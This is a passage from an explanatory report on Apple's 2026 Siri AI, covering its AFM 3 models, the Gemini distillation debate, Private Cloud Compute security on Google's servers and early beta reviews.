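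| Deletion | After 30 days, after one year or never | The same options in the beta, but not in Apple's announcement | Confirmed |
| Beta label | In internal versions, and perhaps at release | Apple announced a beta for users | Confirmed |
| Google's technology | Gemini would help power Siri | Apple built its new models "in collaboration with Google" | Confirmed |
| Publicity for Google's role | Apple would say little | Absent from the Siri AI press release, but executives explained it to journalists | Changed |
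| Other chatbots | A choice that included ChatGPT and Gemini | ChatGPT only | Absent, except for ChatGPT |

Some of the confirmed items are better evidence for Gurman's sources than others. A chatbot app that accepts files was an easy guess, since Gurman had called file uploads standard. The swipe from the top centre and the exact choice of 30 days, one year or forever would have been much harder to guess, so his sources clearly had good information about the design.

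Gurman was also right that Apple would avoid the word "chatbot". In its release, Apple called Siri AI a "conversational assistant". According to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple’s upcoming ChatGPT-like Siri will have auto-deleting chats* (2026), he had also reported that internal versions of iOS 27 included a switch for leaving the Siri beta. Apple did not mention such a switch in June.

Apple's treatment of Google was more complicated than he expected. Apple left Google out of the announcement most customers would see, but explained Google's role to journalists, who were likely to ask about it. Hours after the keynote, Federighi told them that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none", but in the same talk he showed a diagram that, according to TechRadar, marked all the new models as jointly developed with Google.

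### Switching to ChatGPT

The largest difference between the reports and the announcement was in which chatbots could connect to Siri. Siri has been able to use ChatGPT since iOS 18.2. In May, MacRumors (2026) reported that a feature called Extensions would let other companies' chatbots connect too. Apple did not announce Extensions at WWDC, and two days later *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Pritchard, 2026) called it a very important missing feature.

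Users of the Siri app can still switch to ChatGPT. In June, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) described how users hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose between the two. Siri remains the default.

Siri also no longer offers to pass questions to ChatGPT when the chatbot might help, as it did in the previous version of macOS, at least on the Mac. In macOS 27, ChatGPT answers only when the user asks for it, according to MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026).

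That should prevent the ChatGPT fault from February's tests.

Apple may still add other chatbots. On the day iOS 27 came out, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that pdfu, the forum member who had found the waitlist code, also found a mechanism called Model Delegation. It would let Claude appear as a Siri extension in the same way as ChatGPT. The code is consistent with Gurman's May report that Apple had tested a connection to Claude, but it doesn't show whether Apple and Anthropic have agreed to offer one.

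## The models behind Siri and what they take from Gemini

Siri itself uses the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3) to answer, whichever other chatbots Apple lets people add. Apple described the family's five models in a research post on 8 June. The memory requirements in the table come from iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini*.

| Model | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | General language and image understanding, with 3 billion parameters | Devices with 8 GB of memory |
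| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Adds expressive voices and better dictation, with 20 billion parameters | Newer devices with at least 12 GB |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Handles most server requests | Servers with Apple's own chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Creates and edits images | Servers with Apple's own chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and agentic tool use | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres |

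The D in ADM stands for diffusion, as 9to5Mac explained. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

One spoken request can use several of these models. Federighi told journalists after the keynote that models on the device turn speech into text, read the screen and produce Siri's voice, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI in iOS 27*. The phone would probably transcribe the question about Mom's flight and speak the reply, while a server model worked out the answer.

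Apple has not said which server model that would be. Searching an email for a flight number and then checking a live tracker is agentic tool use, which Cloud Pro is designed to handle. Siri may therefore need its largest model for the features that Apple promised in 2024. iDrop News, however, expected Cloud Pro to get little use at first, since it handles only the most sophisticated requests.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters on a phone

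AFM 3 Core is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). Core Advanced is a sparse model that has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

A phone stores apps and files in flash storage and copies what it is using into memory, which is faster but smaller. Language models normally need all their parameters in memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 20 billion parameters would take 10 GB, leaving 2 GB on a 12 GB iPhone for the operating system and every open app. The active part of Core Advanced would need only 0.5 to 2 GB.

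The 4-bit figure is an assumption and is probably too high. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) studied Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro without opening any of Apple's model files. The file holding the parameters was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. Apple had already used 2-bit compression for the previous on-device model, according to its *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). At 2 bits, the active part takes 0.25 to 1 GB and the whole model takes 5 GB, which is still a lot for a phone to hold in memory all day.

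Most sparse models would not solve this problem. A typical mixture-of-experts model groups its parameters into blocks called experts and selects a few of them for each token. Any expert might be needed next, and flash is too slow to supply them on demand, so all of them have to be in memory already. If a phone could read 2 GB a second from flash and each token needed 0.5 GB of new experts, loading would take a quarter of a second per token, or 25 seconds for a 100-token reply.

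Core Advanced avoids most of this loading by choosing experts for the whole prompt:

1. A small dense block reads the prompt and picks the experts that suit it.
2. The device copies those experts from flash into memory, where they join a large group of shared experts that are always active.
3. Together they form an ordinary dense model, which starts writing the reply.
4. During a longer reply, the small block picks again from time to time. Simon found that it did so about every 32 tokens.

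At the speeds above, loading half a gigabyte once would add a quarter of a second to the whole reply. Later changes add more time, but the shared experts never have to move. The drawback is that a model that mostly uses the same parameters can't specialise as much.

Apple also sets the number of active parameters for each feature. The new voices and dictation use 1 billion, and harder tasks can use more.

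Simon's measurements suggest that the design saves memory. Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models were using about 2.1 GB, while an open model of the same class was using about 16 GB. The safety software used about a third of Apple's total and includes two 300-million-parameter models that seem to screen requests. Simon ran the tests on a Mac with 48 GB of memory and a much bigger battery than a phone's, so they don't show how quickly Core Advanced runs on an iPhone.

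### Instruction-Following Pruning

Apple based this design on a technique its researchers published in January 2025, a year before the agreement with Google. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts pruning, in which engineers shrink a model by removing the parameters it needs least. Engineers normally prune a model once, so a programmer and a history student get the same smaller model. The paper's method instead selects which parameters to remove based on the prompt.

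They pruned the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of a language model's capacity. Each block expands the numbers that represent a token into a longer list, applies a simple function, and shrinks the list again:

F(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

Here X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and σ is the function. The researchers then multiplied the longer list by a mask, m, made up of ones and zeros:

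F(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number in the list by the matching number in the mask. A zero in the mask removes the matching entry in the list, so the computer can skip one column of W₁ and one row of W₂. The mask always keeps the same number of entries, so every pruned model is the same size.

A separate model with 302 million parameters reads the prompt, scores the entries and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The researchers trained it together with the main model. They first cut long texts into chunks and used each chunk to choose the parameters for predicting the next one. Then they trained both models on several million examples of instructions and answers.

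The method was tested on models of 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters, each pruned to 3 billion. The table compares some of the scores for the model pruned from 9 billion with those of an ordinary 3-billion model and the unpruned original.

| Test | Ordinary 3B | 9B pruned to 3B | Full 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
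| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |
| Common-sense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 74.3 |

Planning matters most for an assistant like Siri, which has to decide which actions to take. On the planning test, the pruned model nearly matched the full one, but the pruned 12-billion model scored only 37.5, so the size of the gain may be partly due to luck. On open-ended requests, pruning closed only about a third of the gap between the ordinary small model and the full one, and on WinoGrande the pruned model did worse than the ordinary small one. The pruned model's advantages did not come from extra data, since it trained on 5 trillion tokens and the ordinary small model trained on 9 trillion.

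Pruning also shortened the wait for the first token, from 0.85 to 0.47 seconds with a 4,000-token prompt. The 0.47 seconds included 0.11 seconds for choosing and loading the parameters. Hou and colleagues ran these tests on graphics chips and did not measure loading from a phone's flash storage.

Apple changed the method for Core Advanced. The researchers had picked individual rows and columns and kept the same ones for the whole answer, while Apple groups parameters into experts and picks new experts during long replies. Picking again should help when the subject changes. When training on conversations, the researchers had used only the first message to choose parameters, and parameters that suit a question about a flight may not suit a later one about dinner.

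The paper also helps explain why Apple uses so many shared experts. Prompts on related subjects, such as mathematics and physics, activated similar parameters, and in the model's first layer almost all prompts activated similar ones. Reloading those parameters for each request would waste time.

### What Apple said about Gemini

Core Advanced therefore owes its central idea to Apple. Its training is another matter, and Apple's wording about Google has varied.

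Apple and Google announced in January that Apple would base its next models on Gemini. At the June keynote, Apple said it had developed the models with Google using the technologies behind Gemini, then adapted them for its devices and servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). In its research post the same day, Apple called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not use the word Gemini.

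In the passages that iDrop News quotes from Apple's security post about Google's data centres, Google supplies hardware, including its Titan security chip, while Apple controls the software. These passages explain where Cloud Pro runs but don't cover its training.

Federighi was more specific in the executives' talk to journalists, where he said that Apple used "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". This rules out the public versions of Gemini, but not a version that Google made only for Apple, which is what Bloomberg had reported in November 2025.

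Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, gave the clearest account of the training. He said Apple had built four of the models for its own chips and trained them on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. He said Apple had also "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Subramanya said the fifth model, Cloud Pro, was similar in quality to Gemini's best models, but he did not explain how Apple or Google had trained it.

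Distillation uses one model's outputs to improve another. In the simplest form, engineers give a large model many prompts, collect its answers, and train a smaller model to produce similar ones. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities without copying its parameters.

Some later articles broadened Subramanya's account. MacRumors summed up Google's contribution as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes that phrase to Subramanya himself. It also describes all five models as distilled, though his remark about Gemini's outputs covered only four.

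### Adapted, distilled or separate

People have read these statements in three main ways. 9to5Mac thought Apple had started with Gemini's foundation models, rebuilt them for its own chips and retrained them with its own data. Bloomberg's report of the talk, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (carried by Bloomberg Government), similarly described Apple as relying on Google models that differ from the ones Google uses.

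AppleInsider argued that Gemini had helped only through distillation and training, and that the result was purely Apple's technology. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* guessed that Apple had already been working on Core Advanced and then improved it with Gemini's outputs. iDrop News went furthest, calling Apple's models "cousins of Gemini" that Apple had built entirely independently.

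The claim of complete independence can't be right, because Subramanya said that Gemini's outputs had refined four of the models. Simon also found that Core Advanced's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Developers normally choose a tokenizer before training begins, so the match suggests that Apple used Google's technology from early on. But anyone can use Gemma's tokenizer, and the match doesn't show that Apple also started with Google's parameters.

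The designs of AFM 3 Cloud and Core Advanced are better evidence for the distillation reading, because neither model could be a straightforward copy of Gemini. AFM 3 Cloud is a revised version of Apple's 2025 server model, which splits its work between parallel tracks and uses experts within them. Core Advanced uses Apple's pruning method.

But a model's design doesn't show where its parameters came from. Hou and colleagues converted a dense model that had already been trained, and Apple could have done the same with a model from Google. Apple wrote in its research post that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but didn't explain what the foundation was or who made it. Apple also mentioned training on TPUs, Google's AI chips, but it had used those for its 2024 models too.

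The evidence best supports distillation for the four models built for Apple's chips, though 9to5Mac's version remains possible. Cloud Pro's origin is much less certain. It runs on different chips from the others, Apple compares its quality with Gemini's, and nobody at Apple has described its training in any detail. Either a custom version of Gemini or a large Apple model that learned from Gemini would fit these facts.

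"Powered by Gemini" loosely describes how Apple's models became good enough to use, but it is misleading if it suggests that Siri passes questions to Google's chatbot. How much Apple depends on Google also varies with whether a model is distilled from Gemini or is a version of it. Apple could probably keep running a distilled model without further help, though it would need another teacher model to train the next one. If Cloud Pro is a version of Gemini, Apple needs Google's permission to use it at all.

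### The 1.2 trillion parameters

Neither Apple nor Google has confirmed the best-known figure for the Google model, 1.2 trillion parameters. In June, Apple gave parameter counts for its two on-device models but none for the models on its servers, and the executives did not mention the 1.2 trillion figure in their talk.

Wccftech nevertheless treated the figure as established, and concluded that Apple had licensed a Gemini model of that size solely to distil it. That is possible, but Gurman had given the figure for the spring update that Apple never released. It could be the size of the teacher for Apple's smaller models, of an early version of Cloud Pro, or of a model that Apple has since replaced.

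### How Apple tested its models

Apple's post includes test results. For most of them, Apple's own human graders compared answers from a new model and its 2025 predecessor side by side and chose the one they preferred. They considered how well each answer followed instructions, whether it was true and how clearly it was presented. The last column below is 100 minus the two preference percentages.

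| Test | Preferred the new system | Preferred the old one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

The server model improved far more than the small on-device one. When graders had a preference on text, they chose AFM 3 Cloud over its predecessor 88 per cent of the time and AFM 3 Core over its predecessor 66 per cent of the time. For Core's understanding of images, Apple reported only that people who had a preference chose the new model more than 61 per cent of the time. This is a smaller lead than Core's on text. It looks larger beside Core's 45.6 per cent for text because that figure includes ties.

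Apple also had graders score answers one at a time. AFM 3 Cloud scored about 36 per cent higher than the 2025 server model for overall satisfaction and 21 per cent higher for following instructions. Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by roughly 10 per cent for text and 14 per cent for images, with a 14 per cent gain in mathematics. These are relative gains, and Apple did not publish the underlying scores, so a 10 per cent gain could mean a rise from 50 to 55 points or from 80 to 88.

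Listeners rated Siri's new voices on a five-point scale. Core Advanced scored 4.15, compared with 3.87 for the existing voice system. On casual language, such as a text message read aloud, it scored 4.24 compared with 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable. Dictation also improved on all seven measures tested, including punctuation and whether the text captured the speaker's meaning.

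All these comparisons are between Apple's models and other Apple systems. The 2025 models were a weak baseline, since Apple had gone to Google to improve on them. Subramanya's claim that Cloud Pro is about as good as Gemini's best models most needs support, but Apple published no comparison between them. It also published no scores for agentic tool use, the main reason for having Cloud Pro, or for Core Advanced on general text. It did not give the number of prompts or graders.

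Apple described the results as a snapshot of models still in development and promised a technical report with updated evaluations "later this summer". It published the previous year's report, which compared its models with open models of similar size, on 17 July (Apple, 2025). The 2026 report does not appear to have come out by early December.

In August, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis began testing small models on phones, including the iPhone 17 Pro. The announcement in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Artificial Analysis launches independent AI benchmarks for mobile chips* (2026) did not specify whether the tests included Apple's own model.

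Simon tested Core Advanced against open models. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced finished last of four, though it used about a third of the energy of the best open version. The sample is small, and Apple advises developers in its guide not to use the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. The result is a useful warning for anyone building an app on the model, but it is little evidence of how good the voices and dictation are that Siri gets from it.

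## How Siri requests are protected on Apple's and Google's servers

If a server model answers the question about Mom's flight, the phone has to send it text from her email. End-to-end encryption, which stops Apple from reading synced Siri chats, can't protect this text on the server, because the model has to read it to answer. Most online services rely on rules and promise that their staff will not read such data. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that its staff could not read it, and so that outside researchers could verify this.

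According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a post its security engineers wrote in June 2024, the system has to meet five requirements:

- Stateless computation: a server uses a request only to answer it and then keeps nothing, not even in the logs that engineers use to fix faults.
- Enforceable guarantees: technology has to prevent misuse, because staff can break rules or make mistakes. Someone fixing a network fault might switch on extra logging, for example, so the network equipment must never hold readable requests.
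- No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no way to log in to a working server and look around, even during an emergency.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the whole system, which Apple would be likely to notice.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the working servers run the same version.

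Without the last requirement, users would have to take Apple's word for the other four.

### From the phone to the server and back

Apple has published most of the design. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, checked the phone's side of it by taking apart the software on an iPhone and a Mac. On one of Apple's own servers, the flight question would go through these steps:

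1. The phone gets a long-lived token from Apple, which proves that it may use PCC, and exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs the tokens without seeing their contents. It can later recognise a token as genuine, but can't tell whose phone it came from.
2. The phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers a small group that should be free. It has no information about who is asking.
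3. The phone checks each server's attestation, a cryptographic proof of exactly which software the server is running. It rejects any server whose software is not in Apple's public log.
4. The phone encrypts the question and the email text so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt them.
5. The request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay handles the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request, and it removes the address before passing the request to Apple.
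6. One server decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the answer.
7. The server deletes the request. It also clears the memory it used from time to time, and chooses new encryption keys for its disk whenever it restarts, so nobody can read anything it left there by accident.

The public log is the main safeguard against Apple itself. Apple can add entries to it but can't remove one without detection. If Apple released software that secretly copied requests, phones wouldn't send requests to servers running it until Apple had logged it, and the entry would leave permanent evidence.

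But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad release could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. The design therefore relies partly on the fear of being caught to keep Apple honest.

Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers, as in step 2, limits the damage if an attacker takes over one machine. Suppose there were 10,000 servers, the attacker controlled one, and each phone encrypted its request for ten chosen at random. There would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker's server could decrypt any given request. If someone sent 100 requests, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that the server could decrypt at least one. The attacker could not choose whose requests these were, but their contents could still identify people. An email about Mom's flight, for example, may well contain the family's names.

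### The move to Google's data centres

For two years, every PCC request ran on Apple's own chips. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its most demanding work would run in Google Cloud. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs there, so the flight question may go to Google's servers.

Apple had built its original servers around the security hardware in the iPhone. Google's machines don't have that hardware, so Apple used confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from a machine's operator while the machine processes it. Three companies supply the parts:

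- Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. A cloud company can normally inspect the virtual machines on its servers, but TDX shuts it out.
- Nvidia's Confidential Computing does a similar job on the graphics chips that run the model. It also encrypts data on its way to and from them.
- Google's Titan chip checks that the server has started up with the right low-level software.

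Writing from Google's side in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) said the result protects the entire path from the main processor to the graphics chip.

Confidential computing usually protects a virtual machine from the host, the software that runs the physical server. Apple also wanted proof of what the host was running, because a malicious host might still learn secrets indirectly through a side channel, such as patterns in how a program uses memory. Google and Apple therefore built an open-source version of the host software for outsiders to inspect.

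Apple also divided the work inside each server. Incoming data could contain a malicious request, so a separate process handles it first. The server regularly restarts the software that runs the model. The attestation keys are in a different virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who broke into the first process would still have to get through the other barriers.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC. Because nobody can secretly change past entries, the ledger should make it harder to add an unknown machine unnoticed. For parts that an attacker could use to steal data, attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust, the chips or keys on which all later checks rest, from independent vendors. With a single root, anyone who broke it could make a tampered server look genuine.

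InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concluded that breaking only Intel's, Nvidia's or Google's technology would not defeat the checks. That seems to be the aim, but Apple promised two roots only for the most sensitive parts and did not explain which vendors' roots cover which part. InfoQ also wrote that Apple tracks every component without relying on Google's attestation. In its post, Apple claims less than that and doesn't explain who checks a machine before it is added to the ledger.

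Apple takes high-resolution images of the components in its own servers, seals each server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams then check the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. In its June post, Apple did not mention equivalent inspections for Google's machines.

### What Google can and cannot see

Google owns the buildings and the servers, but Apple's devices trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved. If Google changed the software on a server, the server's attestation would change too, and phones would stop sending it requests.

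The table shows how the design divides the information in a request. Apple has not published a list of what Google can observe, so the last row is partly inferred from the design.

| Where the request goes | Information available there | Information kept from it |
|---|---|---|
| The outside relay | The phone's internet address | The question, the email text and the answer |
| Apple's load balancer and gateway | A one-time token and which model the request needs | The phone's address and the contents |
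| The protected part of a PCC server | The question and the email text, until it has answered | The phone's address and the user's Apple Account |
| Google's staff and ordinary systems | The state of the hardware, and the timing and amount of encrypted traffic | The contents and the user's identity |

Google should therefore be able to tell that its PCC servers are busy on a Monday morning, but not that somebody is asking about a flight. It also could not use the question for advertising or to train Gemini, because it would never have a readable copy.

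Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government demanded data from Google that Apple would have refused to provide. If the protections work, Google has no readable requests to hand over. It also couldn't obey an order to install software that records future requests, because phones would reject it. A government would have to either make Apple approve such software, which would add an entry to the public log, or physically attack the hardware. Sandhu's question still matters for physical attacks, and the answer may depend on which country the servers are in. Apple and Google had not disclosed the locations when InfoQ wrote about the move.

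Sandhu also called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". Apple's account supports this, since Apple moved the work to Google Cloud to run its most demanding model. The design's commercial origin doesn't prevent it from protecting people's data.

### Attacks on the hardware

Nvidia's promise that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data is too strong. Published attacks such as TEE.fail have shown that someone with physical access to a server can attach equipment to its memory connections and recover keys that confidential computing should protect.

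Such an attack could harm PCC in two ways. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could make a fake server look like a genuine one running approved software, so phones would send it requests. An attacker might also read data from a genuine server while it was working. Both risks are more worrying in a data centre that Apple does not run, because Apple has to rely on Google's guards and staff to keep intruders away from the machines.

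Several measures in Apple's June post address attacks like TEE.fail, though the post does not name it. If a server needs attestation from two vendors, a key stolen from one is not enough to fake the server. A fake server would also be missing from the hardware ledger, though Apple has not explained whether phones check the ledger or rely on Apple to do it.

Neither measure would give much protection against a corrupt technician with access to a genuine, listed server. Apple's main defence here is non-targetability, which means that the technician could perhaps read some of the requests that reached that server but could not direct a particular politician's requests to it. Apple accepted this risk in 2024, when it wrote that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data from a server during processing. It aimed to make such attacks expensive, easy to detect and useless for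 targeting a chosen person.

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, made a similar argument at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), he described four levels of cloud AI security, from services that rely on policy (Level 0) to ones that also defend against side channels and supply-chain tampering (Level 3). The levels are useful for comparing services, but Apple devised them, and Level 3 closely matches the protections it had just announced.

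### What researchers found on Apple's own servers

All detailed outside testing so far has been of the older system on Apple's chips. Dittmar and colleagues, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt, studied a Mac mini and an iPhone 16 running software from before iOS 27. They turned off some of the Mac's security features to watch its programs exchange data, then changed the stored tokens to see what the servers would accept.

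The devices did follow Apple's published protocol, but the servers skipped some of the checks on tokens:

- They accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- They accepted one-time tokens alongside a long-lived token from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have stopped this.
- They did not verify the signature on the long-lived token. The check was in Apple's published source code but did not seem to be active.

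These flaws weaken Apple's control over who uses its servers and how much, but they wouldn't let anyone read another person's request. The researchers also found a weakness more relevant to privacy. Each one-time token is stored with a value that links it to the phone's long-lived token. Someone who controlled a PCC server could use that value to tell that several requests came from the same phone, though not whose phone. Apple reduces the risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that processes the request.

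Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

They also tested whether earlier requests affected later answers and found no effect. This is consistent with Apple's promise to keep nothing, but it is weak evidence, because a server could store requests without using them in its replies. Stronger evidence would have to come from the server software. Apple publishes that software in the form the servers run, but only part of its source code. Outsiders can't rebuild the whole system from source to check that the two match, which matters given the inactive signature check.

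Users also have little control over what leaves their devices. On the Mac, proofreading stayed on the device, but summarising an email used PCC. The software selected where to run each task without notifying the user, and it had no setting to keep everything on the device.

To measure the quality of the server model that Apple later replaced with AFM 3, the researchers built their own chatbot on top of PCC and gave it thousands of multiple-choice questions between December 2025 and early March 2026. When they used Apple's 2024 method, which shows the model five solved examples first, it scored noticeably lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than Apple had reported. When they asked it to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.7 to 22.8 per cent ahead, and the gap to the best models grew on a harder version of the test.

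Some questions, especially in engineering, physics and chemistry, sent the model into endless loops of reasoning. In those cases, the median wait was 22 seconds, and the model gave no answer.

A more serious security flaw became public on 31 July. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the security company's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found a mistake in the program that sets up a PCC server when it starts. The mistake let him write files with the highest level of access and send some of the server's telemetry (its record of how it is working) to a machine he controlled. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) describes this telemetry as data linked to the AI requests the server was processing. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000.

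The attack relied on control over the instructions a server loads at start-up, so the attacker would probably have to be an insider or have already broken into Apple's systems. Selmanaj found the flaw with the simulated server that Apple provides to researchers, and one of the missing safeguards was visible in Apple's published code as an empty function. The discovery is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the system. It also shows that attestation can prove that a server runs the published software, but not that the software is free of mistakes.

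### What the audit covers

Apple also pays an independent auditor to examine PCC and publishes the results as SOC 3 reports, a standard type of public report on a company's internal controls. The reports cover how Apple prepares its servers, monitors them and protects the information on them. Each report covers 12 months, and Apple issues a new one every quarter.

The audit is useful because users can't inspect a server's hardware. But Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services, so the reports don't show whether Siri's answers are accurate or its models behave properly. The newest report listed on 2 September covered the year to 30 April 2026, which ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

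### Whether the promised protections have arrived

The protections for PCC on Google Cloud were incomplete on 8 June. Apple wrote that the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period". People who tested Siri AI during the summer may therefore have sent personal data to Google's data centres before all the protections were in place. Apple did not specify which protections were missing.

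Apple also promised to publish the software for inspection, provide research tools and give researchers access to working servers in a research mode. It said an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow "later this year".

Apple's June announcement implied that the full protections would be ready for the September release, but there is no clear public confirmation that they were. On 16 July, that announcement was still the newest post on Apple's security blog.

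The security guide has changed since June, but the evidence that Apple has added Google Cloud to it is weak. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from an automated tracker of company policies, lists changes on 7 July and 14 August. Its summary of the July change lists eight design principles and does not mention Google. At least two of those principles were already in the guide in February, when Dittmar and colleagues cited its pages on them, so the tracker may have just started covering more of the guide.

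Apple was faster with the original PCC. It announced the system in June 2024 and released the guide, the simulated server and parts of the source code that October, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. It also offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. On the same timetable, the Google Cloud material would have come out in October 2026, though "later this year" could mean as late as the end of December.

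The new system is also harder for researchers to study on their own computers. They can run a simulated PCC server on an ordinary Mac because PCC originally used Apple's chips, but a Mac can't reproduce the security hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. They will need the access to working servers that Apple promised. Until they have it, users mostly have to trust what Apple and its suppliers say about the part of PCC that handles Siri's hardest requests.

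## What testers found between June and the September release

Outsiders still know little about the servers that handle Siri's hardest requests, but they have been able to test its answers since June, when journalists installed the first developer beta of iOS 27. Apple opened the public beta in July.

Nearly all the detailed tests date from that summer, before Apple had finished the software. In most of them, one reviewer used one phone, chose the requests and judged the answers. Such tests can show what Siri AI is able to do, but not how often it succeeds.

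### The first developer beta

Cult of Mac spent a week with the first developer beta and repeated Apple's keynote demonstrations with the reviewer's own data. Siri AI did as well as it had in the keynote in nearly all of them. This was a useful check that the demonstrations showed working software, after the trouble over those from 2024.

In Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026), a reviewer using the same beta on an iPhone 17 Pro asked Siri to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text and check whether it would be open at the weekend. Siri did both, then drafted a reply and scheduled lunch when asked. The task was similar to the request about Sam's restaurant, but added a web search.

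The reviewer also asked Siri to plan the day. Siri picked out overdue tasks from a work email, suggested going to lunch and reminded the reviewer to reply to an invitation.

*I spent a week with Siri AI*, from Tom's Guide, was less favorable overall. Siri correctly compared the efficiency of two electric cars using Tom's Guide reviews, which saved the reviewer a lot of reading. But it often had trouble with follow-up questions. When it suggested making a reminder from a text message, the reviewer still had to type in the details.

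Some testers could not get answers even to simple questions. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one tester reported asking Siri for the date of the next Friday the 13th and repeatedly getting the message "Uh oh, something went wrong." Another said they had seen the same error since the first beta.

### Searching messages and email

Personal search did not work fully on the first day because the phone still had to build its Spotlight index. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found that this could take several days and noted Apple's advice to leave the phone plugged in for longer. Someone who asked about Mom's flight right after installing the beta might have got no answer, even with her email in the inbox.

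The published test closest to that question is in Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026), which is based on a month of using the developer betas on an iPhone Air. The reviewer asked Siri for the details of an upcoming flight to London, and it found the right departure and arrival times. This was a little easier than Apple's 2024 example because the flight was the reviewer's own and the question did not require live tracking.

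Siri also worked out what food the reviewer's girlfriend liked from notes and old messages, without being told who she was. It was worse with photos, and mistook her for the reviewer's sister a few times. When asked for pictures of the sisters, it showed a caption with black space below it.

Federico Viticci, by contrast, wrote in MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, published on the day of the public beta, that personal context had "literally never worked" for him. He asked Siri when his team had taken time off the previous summer. An email in his Mail app contained the answer, but Siri found only a vague mention of a colleague's break.

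He found that Siri was reliable with recent texts but struggled with older ones. The messages' age can't be the whole explanation, because Gizmodo's reviewer got correct answers from messages sent at the start of a relationship. MacStories asked whether the index could handle dozens of apps and years of content, which seems a reasonable worry. Neither article establishes whether Siri's failures came from gaps in the index or from mistakes in searching it.

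In Engadget's tests, Siri could find delivery updates in Apple's Mail app but not in the Gmail app. It probably would not have found Mom's flight either for an iPhone owner who reads email only in the Gmail app.

### Web answers

Most reviewers thought Siri's general knowledge was good enough for everyday questions. Late in the beta, Mayo (2026) wrote in *The New Siri AI* that he now took trivia questions to Siri first because it was much easier to open than ChatGPT.

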